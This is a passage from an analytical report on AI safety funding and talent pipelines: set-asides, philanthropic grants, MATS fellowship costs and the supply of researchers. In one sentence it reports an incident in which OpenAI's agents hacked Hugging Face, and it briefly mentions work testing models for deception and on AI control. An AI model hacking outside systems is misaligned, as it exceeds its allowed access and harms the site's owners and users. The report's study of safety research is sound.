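| Alzheimer's | Yearly sums, no fixed share | NIH | Yes, many from other disciplines | Not its purpose |
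| Clean energy | No | Each government | Probably, but too little new money came to test it | Little evidence |

Binding rules delivered the money, unlike most voluntary ones. The two set-asides lasted for decades, through changes of government and research fashion, so researchers could plan careers around them. This security probably matters more to a small field than to a large one, because a bad year can close the few laboratories a small field has. But the Alzheimer's case shows that a set-aside isn't the only way to get reliable money. Determined campaigners and a sympathetic Congress achieved more in five years than a fixed share would have, while both lasted.

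It is hard to choose the right share for a set-aside. Neither 5% nor 10% came from an estimate of what the research needed. Watson's figure came out of a press conference, and even the nanotechnology campaigners' 10% was partly a round number, although Maynard could justify the first $50 million of it. A share that is right at the start can become too large if the problem shrinks, as with AIDS, or too small if the danger grows faster than the budget. A set-aside for AI safety would be especially exposed to the second risk. The difficulty of choosing a share also applies to proposals that AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

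In every case where someone carefully checked how projects were classified, they found doubtful ones, and the people who had classified the work were also the ones who spent the money or answered for it. Having outside reviewers read a sample of projects each year would improve classification at little cost, since GAO needed only the abstracts or applications in most cases. Reviewing AI projects would be harder because some safety work also makes the model more capable, whereas a toxicologist can test a finished nanoparticle without improving it. Reviewers would need a rule for dividing such projects between safety and capabilities, which the nanotechnology agencies never had.

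A set-aside should grow no faster than the supply of researchers allows. Raising nanotechnology's safety share from 2.9% to 10% in 2006 would have required agencies to find good uses for another $92 million in one year, nearly two and a half times what they were already spending on safety. Adding one percentage point a year would have taken seven years and required about $13 million more each year, assuming the total budget stayed the same. Alzheimer's research absorbed a faster increase, but it could recruit from all of American biomedicine, and its newcomers already knew how to run a laboratory.

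Reserving money did the least, on its own, to influence the main research programme. Nanotechnology's regulators got useful results because they attended meetings with the research agencies and had decisions to make, such as whether a sunscreen was safe to sell. Genome ethics had a more secure budget, but no decision had to wait for its findings. A funder who wants safety research to change how people build AI would therefore have to make a decision wait for its findings, for example by requiring a developer to respond to them in writing before releasing a model.

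## What has grant money for AI safety bought?

No share of research funding is reserved for AI safety. Researchers who study it outside the AI companies rely on a few philanthropists, some small government programmes and gifts from the companies. The first large grant competition, in 2015, was worth about $7 million. Funding for these researchers reached roughly $500 million in 2025 and may triple in 2026. The grants have paid for several organisations that would probably have started later, or never, without them. It is much harder to show that the grants caused the rise in safety's share of AI papers, since most of the new safety papers have no visible link to a safety funder.

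### From open competitions to very large grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, ran the 2015 competition after Elon Musk gave it $10 million. Expert reviewers picked 37 projects from about 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, added money to the competition and later became the largest funder in the field. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

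Most of the main programmes since then have also announced a sum and invited anyone qualified to apply:

| Programme | Year | Sum | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's competition | 2015 | about $7 million | 37 projects |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million | Peer-reviewed grants, mostly to universities |
| AI Safety Fund, from companies and foundations | 2023 | over $10 million | Several rounds, one with over 100 proposals |
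| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science | 2025 | $10 million | 27 grants |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | 2025 | about $40 million, or more if proposals were good | Projects in 21 research areas |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK government | 2025–2026 | £27 million | 60 projects, up to £1 million each |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's call | 2026 | up to $10 million | Up to $300,000 or $1 million each |

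These sums overlap because the same few funders support several programmes. Open Philanthropy paid for part of NSF's programme. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, also contributed to the last two programmes in the table and to the AI Safety Fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the project, also lists Anthropic and Amazon as backers.

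Company money can make outside research less independent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with help from several foundations, and the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over. The Forum therefore manages a fund for independent research on its members' products. Nothing suggests that it has favoured its members, but a critic of those companies might hesitate to apply.

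The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* is narrower than the others, funding only research on the dangers of large numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) interacting with each other. Only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count are on multi-agent safety, so this call supports a topic researchers have mostly ignored. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was much broader. It covered 21 research areas and offered extra money for good proposals, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses language models to check its entries.

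Together the seven programmes come to roughly $130 million over eleven years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution. The group, led by Geoffrey Irving, works on mathematical and experimental methods for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

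Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own staff's research instead of open calls. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how it has sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed makes sense if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, but it leaves less time to find out whether somebody else would have funded the same work.

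### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people who seek or give grants, has comparable estimates for the other philanthropic funders:

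| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
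| Four smaller funders | about $19 million | at least $10 million |
| Total | about $554 million | about $1.8 billion |

Both totals are probably too high. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is an estimate from public grant listings, and using the foundation's own figure lowers that year's total to about $505 million. Some money may also be counted twice, since one funder can give money to another. The 2026 figure for Longview is twice the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

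The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the weakest estimate in the table. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants through its "AI resilience" programme, and the bulletin extrapolated from that figure. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme covers biological defences, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. If the $250 million were divided equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $60 million, and the 2026 total would fall to about $1.6 billion. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the foundation was still advertising for its first specialist grantmaker.

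Only part of this money pays for research. Coefficient Giving's technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's advertisement for a grantmaking fellowship. That is well under half of what the foundation committed, and much of the rest went to policy work, training and events. If half of the other funders' money went to research, philanthropists paid for somewhat more than $200 million of safety research that year. Many of the 2026 commitments also cover several years. Coefficient Giving is giving the research group Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, $68 million over three.

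Even the full total is small next to what companies spend on AI development. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, about 13 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in the whole year. OpenAI's figure includes salaries, compute for training and experiments, and its own safety research. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, or about $800 for every dollar of safety grants. Most of this went to data centres, which also serve customers, and Amazon's part includes warehouses. Neither comparison measures safety's share of AI research, which also depends on how much safety research the companies do themselves.

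But the grants are becoming large relative to the number of safety researchers. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, many of them at companies or public bodies that don't depend on grants. A total of $1.6 billion would come to about $1.5 million per researcher. The field can't hire fast enough to spend that total on new staff in one year, so much of it will go to higher salaries and compute, or be spent in later years. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to budget more for salaries and compute.

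### When a grant adds research

Grant money has most clearly bought safety research when it started a project nobody else was paying for. Manifund, a platform that lets individual "regrantors" give away a budget as they see fit, describes its early grants in unusual detail in *Regranting in 2026*. In January 2024, for example, one regrantor gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants to write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. The result was WMDP, one of the safety benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study. A university department would probably not have given two students that much money.

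A grant can also buy the time of someone who would otherwise have worked on something else. Manifund paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness so that he didn't have to spend that time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI company officially commissioned. Tsimerman's institute is a far more expensive attempt to get researchers to change what they work on. Established mathematicians probably find this hard, as biomedical scientists do.

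Moving into AI safety may be easier than it looks if somebody states the problems in the terms of other fields. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sorts open problems by mathematical field, so a logician can go straight to a question about when two programs that read each other's code will cooperate. The problems require no experience in AI safety. Such a list costs very little compared with a $10 million institute, and a mathematician who solves one of the problems can still publish the theorem in her own field. But that also makes it easy for her to return to her old subject afterwards.

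Some safety research needs equipment more than people. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company's own staff are best placed to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, which outsiders often can't get. A grant that pays for compute could therefore make a different kind of research possible. Resolution will spend part of its $160 million on compute, though it plans no large training runs. The OpenAI Foundation intends to give its safety grantees AI resources as well as money. But philanthropists can't buy access to a company's unreleased models without its agreement.

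The size of the grant matters too. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists which of 105 research areas would make measurable progress with an extra $10 million over two years. All but one named at least one area they considered both important and likely to progress. The best-rated areas included tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for monitoring AI agents. The specialists considered eight other areas important but thought $10 million would achieve little there. These included protecting models from theft and understanding how models reason internally. Often only three or four specialists rated an area, and many had published on the areas they rated, which would tend to make them optimistic. Still, the survey gives some support for making a few very large grants, since several programmes in the first table each spread about $10 million over many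 projects.

Grants add nothing when they pay for work that would have happened anyway. This is easy to overlook because the project still produces papers and its researchers are grateful. Manifund acknowledges that this may have happened when its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already given Apollo $2 million. Apollo would have existed without the later money, although it might have grown more slowly.

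A grant that replaces another funder's money can still increase AI safety's share of AI research, depending on where the displaced money goes. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a laboratory that a second foundation was about to support. The field gains a project if the second foundation spends its $1 million on other safety work, but gains nothing if it spends the money on malaria. Similarly, a professor who wins a safety grant for work her department would have supported anyway could use the freed money to hire a student for capabilities research.

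Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for people to start ambitious safety organisations, and the foundation thinks many of the best candidates work at frontier AI companies. Recruiting a founder from a team that trains more capable models does far more for the safety share than recruiting one from a company's safety team, because it shrinks capabilities research as well as adding safety research. When a founder leaves a safety team, the company loses some safety research, at least until it replaces her. A list of new organisations doesn't show which kind of team each founder left.

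Manifund uses a calculation borrowed from venture capital to argue that its early grants succeeded. In 2023 it gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund estimates that if the money had bought shares that rose in value with each later grant, they would now be worth $7.6 million. That is 53 times the original amount and more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting. The calculation shows that Manifund spotted the group before a much larger funder came to like it, but it doesn't measure the quality of the research because it includes no research results. Manifund also chose its examples from its most successful grants.

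A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, as economists have done for NIH grants. The Alignment Project could run this test, and so could the AI Safety Fund, whose reviewers chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If most of the rejected researchers carried out their safety projects anyway, the money had little effect. Coefficient Giving's largest grants can't be studied this way because it found the recipients itself, so there is no list of near misses.

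### What the conference papers show

Without such a test, the best available evidence comes from the papers themselves. The three-conference count included a text search of the safety papers for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of them. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes small grants to individuals) in 10, and FLI in 8.

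Open Philanthropy therefore appears in only about 5% of the safety papers, although it is by far the largest philanthropic funder of the field. Raising the 2026 safety share at these conferences by one percentage point would require replacing about 120 other papers with safety papers. That is as many papers as researchers credited to Open Philanthropy over eight years. Most of the 600 links aren't evidence of grants. Some are to authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employers pay them.

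The share of safety papers linked to safety organisations or funders has also fallen, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be searched, or 16%. With only nine papers, the underlying rate for 2019 could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%, but even 21% is higher than 16%, so the fall is probably real. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the organisations' papers, and correcting for this would barely change the result.

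Over these seven years, linked papers rose thirtyfold, from five to 150, and other safety papers rose about two hundredfold, from four to 804. Both grew much faster than the rest of AI research. The linked papers alone had a growth gap of about 0.29 a year, which would have raised the safety share from 0.2% to 1.3%. The other safety papers account for most of the remaining rise to 8.3%.

One explanation for the falling share of linked papers is that funders started a field that now grows without them. Researchers can use a tool that a grant paid for without having a reason to mention the funder. In 2023 Manifund gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a website for examining what goes on inside models, and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom, who used the money to release a software library for the same purpose. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used Neuronpedia's tools. Some of the many interpretability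 papers at the conferences presumably built on this work. If so, the falling share may reflect the grants' success.

The other explanation is that something other than grants caused the growth. Chatbots became very popular after late 2022, which gave researchers new models to study and companies new reasons to control how their models behave. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose most between 2023 and 2024, before Coefficient Giving's large increases in spending could have led to many published papers. Also, many of the papers are about alignment training, which would probably have attracted researchers without philanthropy.

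The topics that funders chose give some support to this second explanation. According to an analysis cited by Longterm Wiki, 68% of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Yet only 55 of the conference papers are on tests of dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving also credits Redwood Research with pioneering research on control, which even fewer of the papers cover. If grants had driven the growth in conference papers, these topics should be more common.

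However, counting conference papers may miss much of what those grants bought. Evaluators often publish their results as reports for companies and governments, and much control research appears on blogs. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That investigation may have been more valuable than several conference papers.

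Both explanations are probably partly right. Grants seem to have mattered most for the tools, benchmarks and organisations that made safety research easier to take up, while demand for better-behaved chatbots probably brought in most of the people. Citations would help separate the two effects. If the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 rely heavily on datasets and methods that grants paid for, philanthropy deserves more credit than the acknowledgements suggest. Either way, most of the growth now comes from researchers without a link to a safety funder, so one more grant for a popular topic will do little to raise the share.

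### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 60% in 2026 because other funders are growing too. Some organisations depend on it more heavily than these averages. Resolution, for example, has no other funder yet. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several supporters of the research group FAR.AI, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. If that grant is part of the total of over $30 million, Coefficient Giving provided up to 95% of the money.

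A dominant funder can be useful to a small field. It can pay for a whole organisation at once, and persuading one foundation is easier than satisfying six with different forms and deadlines. But if its staff misjudge a subject, there may be nobody else with enough money to correct the mistake. Researchers also learn what the funder likes and write their proposals to match. They may be reluctant to criticise its choices in public, though this is difficult to document because those who know most about it also have the most to lose by speaking. And if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds, the field could face a worse funding crash than young biomedical researchers did after 2003.

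Even with more money, AI safety funders may lack enough people to judge how to spend it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's recruiters predict that a new grantmaker will move over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. They were advertising the jobs and had reason to make them sound important, but the bulletin also lists only two people to distribute the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which suggests a shortage.

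Manifund gives small budgets to many part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, reasoning that someone's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, since people fund the best projects they know about first. The approach spreads decisions among more people, but the thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed.

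The new funders will make the field depend less on one couple and more on how well AI companies do financially. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. The forecast assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is already tied to OpenAI's value. The foundation's shares and related holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It gave away only about $41 million that year, but has since approved $1 billion in grants for all its causes.

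This creates a conflict of interest for research that might hurt a company's sales. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's newest model could lower the value of the endowment that pays for the evaluation. The foundation could reduce this conflict by giving long grants that it can't withdraw, or by letting an outside panel choose the recipients.

A fall in AI share prices would also leave companies with less to spend on capabilities research and donors with less to give to safety research. Safety's share of AI research might hardly change, even as small safety organisations closed. Funders can protect grantees by selling some of their AI shares early and keeping a year or two of promised grants in cash.

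## Do training programmes add safety researchers?

Funders can spend more on salaries only if there are suitable people to hire, so they also pay for programmes that prepare people for AI safety work. Most alumni of the best-known programme, MATS, now work in the field, but nobody has measured how many would have done so without it. Depending on that number, MATS spends from about $50,000 to over $1 million for each researcher it adds. Together, the programmes also train more beginners than safety organisations can easily employ, so training even more may not make the field grow much faster.

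### The route into the field

Newcomers often start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses online, has trained over 7,000 people since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. People who want to do technical work might then attend ARENA, a bootcamp in London where they practise the programming that safety experiments require. SPAR offers part-time research projects with a mentor, and took about 300 people in one recent round. It is cheap to expand because it is remote and pays no stipend.

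The next step is a full-time fellowship, which pays people to do research with an experienced mentor for a few months. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the largest, and Anthropic runs one for people changing career. Fellows then look for jobs at AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government institutes. Not everyone follows this order. Many fellows are still studying for a degree, including 48% of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort.

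### How MATS works

Applicants for MATS's winter 2027 cohort wrote short answers about themselves and their ideas and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who got through and wanted to run experiments took one or two further assessments of their research judgement and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. They then applied to particular mentors, who often held interviews and set their own tests. MATS then matched applicants with mentors using each group's rankings of the other.

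The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. According to MATS (2026), every fellow receives $6,400 a month, with housing, meals and travel covered, and those on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute, twice the limit for other fellows. Fellows can apply to stay on, and roughly 80% of these applications succeeded in recent cohorts, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page.

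MATS has grown quickly. It had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and planned for 80 the following winter. By late 2025 it was taking 100 fellows twice a year, according to its chief executive, Kidd. It made about 120 offers in summer 2026 and added a third yearly cohort, which ran for ten weeks that autumn (MATS, 2026).

Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for 2026. The cost has probably risen since. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, a total of $27,000. For winter 2027, the total is $43,200 at the lower compute limit. If other costs have stayed the same, a fellow now costs about $57,000, or $81,000 on a technical project that uses its whole compute budget. Neither figure includes the time of mentors, who are volunteers.

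MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It previously reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The fall may only reflect the newer fellows in the later group, some of whom may still have been studying or looking for work. MATS had 446 alumni by then, so 75% is about 335 people. That is nearly a third of the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, though Kidd thinks the field has 2,000 to 4,000. About 10% of the pre-2025 alumni founded a safety organisation or team.

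### Why most of them might have come anyway

A training programme that admits only the most promising applicants will produce many safety researchers even if its training is useless, and MATS is very selective. An unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), apparently written for internal use, counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom about one in 18 received an offer. Those who did had persuaded a safety researcher to work with them, and most already wanted a career in the field. Many of them would surely have entered it without MATS.

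Kidd says MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner, and that converting people who would otherwise have done something else matters less. He thinks researchers take a long time to train and need an apprenticeship with someone experienced. He expects that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with safety organisations and hope a mentor answered their emails. Some would succeed, but later, and some would give up.

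In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills make someone a more useful researcher wherever they work, but a better résumé or reference may only change which applicant gets a job that somebody would have filled anyway, although it does make hiring easier. Alumni with good careers were probably more willing to answer the survey.

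Founders differ from other fellows because they create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, believes Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". McAleese counted 19 full-time equivalents there in 2025. If Hobbhahn is right, one fellow added more people to the field than a dozen others who found ordinary jobs, and the average effect per fellow could depend on a handful of people. But he is sympathetic to MATS, and someone else might have started a similar group.

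Some alumni end up doing capabilities research, which lowers the safety share. In an early survey by MATS, three alumni reported working on capabilities, including one who worked on both alignment and the initial training of models. Christopher Clay looked up the careers of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and roughly estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. This is a small loss, unless some of those people would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

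### The study that nobody has run

Clay's dataset is the largest of its kind, but it doesn't show what the alumni would have done without a fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that Clay publicly asked for someone to study this, apparently without success. No programme seems to have published a comparison of its participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. ML4Good, which runs short courses, intends to follow up its rejected applicants.

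MATS already has most of what such a study needs. It put about 63 people on a waiting list in summer 2026, and they were probably much like the last people it accepted. In three earlier cohorts, everything in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Scores on an automated coding test helped predict who got in but were unrelated to those ratings. This is partly because mentors rated only the people they had accepted, so the weakest applicants are missing from the data. Even so, a selection process this noisy must get many decisions wrong.

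One cohort would be too small to tell us much. Suppose that 75% of the 63 lowest-ranked fellows and 60% of the 63 people on the waiting list later work in safety. The 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could easily be chance. Combining three such cohorts would reduce the margin to about nine points. Some people on the waiting list would join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives. That is useful to a funder choosing between programmes, but it wouldn't show what would happen if all the programmes closed.

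Kidd favours independent evaluation in principle, but he doubts that MATS would gain much from a randomised trial that took 6 to 18 months to produce results. A trial would also be a problem for mentors, who volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows. Admitting fellows by lottery might waste some of that time. Following up people on the waiting list avoids these problems because it doesn't change who gets in.

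The nearest thing to a proper evaluation is Holton and Yagudin's 2024 study of AI Safety Camp, a cheaper part-time programme for beginners. They traced 101 people from three of its online camps. Twenty-one had published research on AI or AI safety since the camp, having published none before. Eight of the 21 had no earlier experience in AI or a related subject, and had plausibly changed career because of the camp. If 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000 at the organisers' proposed budgets, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

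That is remarkably cheap, but the true cost may be higher. The camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation from a firm whose directors are former participants. It had no comparison group, and people who sign up for a safety camp are already interested in safety, so some of the eight would have changed career anyway. On the other hand, counting only published researchers leaves out people who went into policy or engineering. Holton and Yagudin looked for a similar estimate for MATS and couldn't find one.

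### From cost per fellow to cost per additional researcher

Let *c* be the cost of a fellow, *p* the fraction of fellows who later work in safety, and *q* the fraction who would have done so without the programme. Then

cost per additional researcher = c/(p − q)

MATS's published estimate of *p* is 0.75, but nobody knows *q*. The table shows how much *q* matters, using Kidd's cost of $40,800 and the higher estimate of $57,000. The table counts everyone who works in safety as a researcher, which overstates the number of researchers.

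| Of 100 fellows, number who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each at $40,800 per fellow | Cost of each at $57,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | $54,400 | $76,000 |
| 25 | 50 | $81,600 | $114,000 |
| 50 | 25 | $163,200 | $228,000 |
| 65 | 10 | $408,000 | $570,000 |
| 70 | 5 | $816,000 | $1,140,000 |

The cost rises steeply at the bottom of the table, where a very selective programme is likely to be. Raising the admission standard could therefore improve the published success rate while making the programme less useful. If a stricter MATS raised *p* from 0.75 to 0.85 but *q* from 0.50 to 0.70, the number of additional researchers per 100 fellows would fall from 25 to 15.

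Competition for jobs raises the cost further. If half of the additional researchers take jobs from equally good candidates who then leave the field, the cost of each net addition doubles. In the third row of the table, that cost would rise from $163,200 to $326,400.

The formula also leaves out faster entry into the field, which Kidd considers MATS's main benefit. If all 75 successful fellows would have entered the field anyway, but six months later, the programme adds no researchers in the long run, but it does add 37.5 years of research, at about $109,000 a year. Holton and Yagudin estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 to support a researcher for a year. MATS's $109,000 comes on top of the researchers' salaries, so this is an expensive way to add research time, though not absurdly so if the next few years matter most.

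Even $408,000 could be a reasonable price for a researcher who stays in the field for ten years, since it comes to $40,800 a year. If the research is only useful for the next two years, the cost is $204,000 a year, and a funder might do better to raise the salaries of experienced people.

### Where the shortage is

The field doesn't lack applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It still projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found working in the whole field a year earlier.

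Unless the field grows much faster than it has, a large share of the 2026 fellows won't find jobs in it. If the field has 4,000 workers, grows by 26% a year (the rate that McAleese's totals imply for technical staff) and loses 5% of its workers each year, employers will have 1,240 jobs to fill a year. If it has 2,000 workers, they will have 620. Fewer than 2,000 fellows will be looking for work, because some will go back to their studies and about a fifth of the alumni in Clay's dataset had done more than one fellowship. New funding may also create jobs faster than before.

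Employers complain most about a lack of experienced people. Beginners need supervision, and an organisation with few senior researchers can't provide it, so it hires only beginners who can already work alone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also predicts that advances in AI will reduce the demand for junior staff. Similarly, generalist jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have both the experience and the knowledge of the field that the employer wants.

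Mentors for fellowships are easier to find than this suggests. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to take 80. Since then, MATS has added mentors faster than fellows. It had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023–24 and little more than one in summer 2026. Many researchers will supervise someone for 12 weeks at MATS's expense, but taking on a permanent employee is a much larger commitment. Kidd still considers the best mentors scarce.

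Research managers could save these senior people time by helping with planning and keeping projects moving while the mentors deal with the science. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor at MATS thought research management had let them accomplish 10% more, and valued it at $3,000. A good research manager doesn't need to be an outstanding researcher, so experienced project leaders from other sciences could do the job. Even so, organisations find these posts especially hard to fill.

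Money seems to be the smallest problem at the moment. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* reports that funding is growing faster than organisations' ability to use it, and that there are more promising ideas than people to lead them. MATS was advertising a new track for founders, so it had reason to emphasise that shortage, but the estimates of philanthropic spending support the same conclusion. Another $4 million could pay for about 100 more fellows at Kidd's figure, but a funder would probably add more researchers by using it to start one organisation that could employ 20 existing fellows.

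### What happens to everyone else

MATS makes offers to about one in 18 applicants. Kidd has acknowledged that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. When he entered the field, someone told him he would have to work out "what tier of god-tier you are", and he wants the field to become less exclusive.

According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. They did better than newcomers, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an anonymous applicant lists rejections from fellowships and internships, mostly in the first round, and recalls one research centre that had 20 places for 600 people. A single account can't show how common repeated rejection is, but this one fits the acceptance rates.

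These rates suggest that a lot of career advice is too optimistic. If someone applies to five fellowships that each accept 3% of applicants, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 14%. The real chance is probably lower, because programmes tend to reject applicants for the same reasons. Success rates among alumni also overstate an applicant's chances. An applicant with a 5.4% chance of an offer from MATS and then a 75% chance of working in safety has about a 4% chance of entering the field through MATS. Strong candidates have much better odds, but few people know in advance how strong they are.

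Kidd thinks that urgent calls for more people are still justified because the work is so important. He says that someone Google rejects can go to another big technology company, but AI safety is too small to offer many second choices. He suggests that many rejected applicants do a computer science PhD or take an ordinary technology job, though he admits this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who expect very powerful AI soon.

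The field and the applicant have different interests. A funder gains if 2,000 people apply and the best 100 are slightly better than the best 100 from a pool of 1,000, but the other 1,900 spend time applying and don't get a place. If each applicant spends three hours on the first stage of a MATS application, 2,203 people spend about 6,600 hours on it, or 55 hours for each offer. That is modest, but an applicant who gives up a job to prepare loses much more. And if rejected applicants take ordinary technology jobs to build their skills, some of them will do capabilities research.

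Programmes could reduce this waste cheaply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling applicants when they met the standard but missed out only for lack of space, and letting strong candidates go straight to the interview stage elsewhere. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes joint recruitment and lists of candidates who have already been assessed.

### Hiring people who are already trained

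Another way to get experienced researchers is to hire them from companies that sell their time. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-learning researchers in IT consultancies, which build and run computer systems for other businesses. Coefficient Giving funded their study, *How much technical talent is there?*, which screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services. Those 403 had about 3.27 million employees in total.

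The team looked for the researchers among them by searching LinkedIn profiles for keywords and having language models assess some of the profiles. It checked these methods against 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand. The median estimate was 1,121 researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The team detected none in 126 of the firms. Firms with 100 to 999 employees together had about 400, roughly as many as the 20 firms with at least 10,000 employees.

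The true number could lie well outside that interval. On the hand-rated profiles, the final method correctly rejected 92.6% of people who weren't machine-learning researchers. A method with that error rate, used alone on 3.27 million employees, would wrongly accept about 240,000 of them. The estimate of 1,121 therefore depends heavily on the team's assumptions about how rare such researchers are. Under the same assumptions, the method found nine researchers at Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees.

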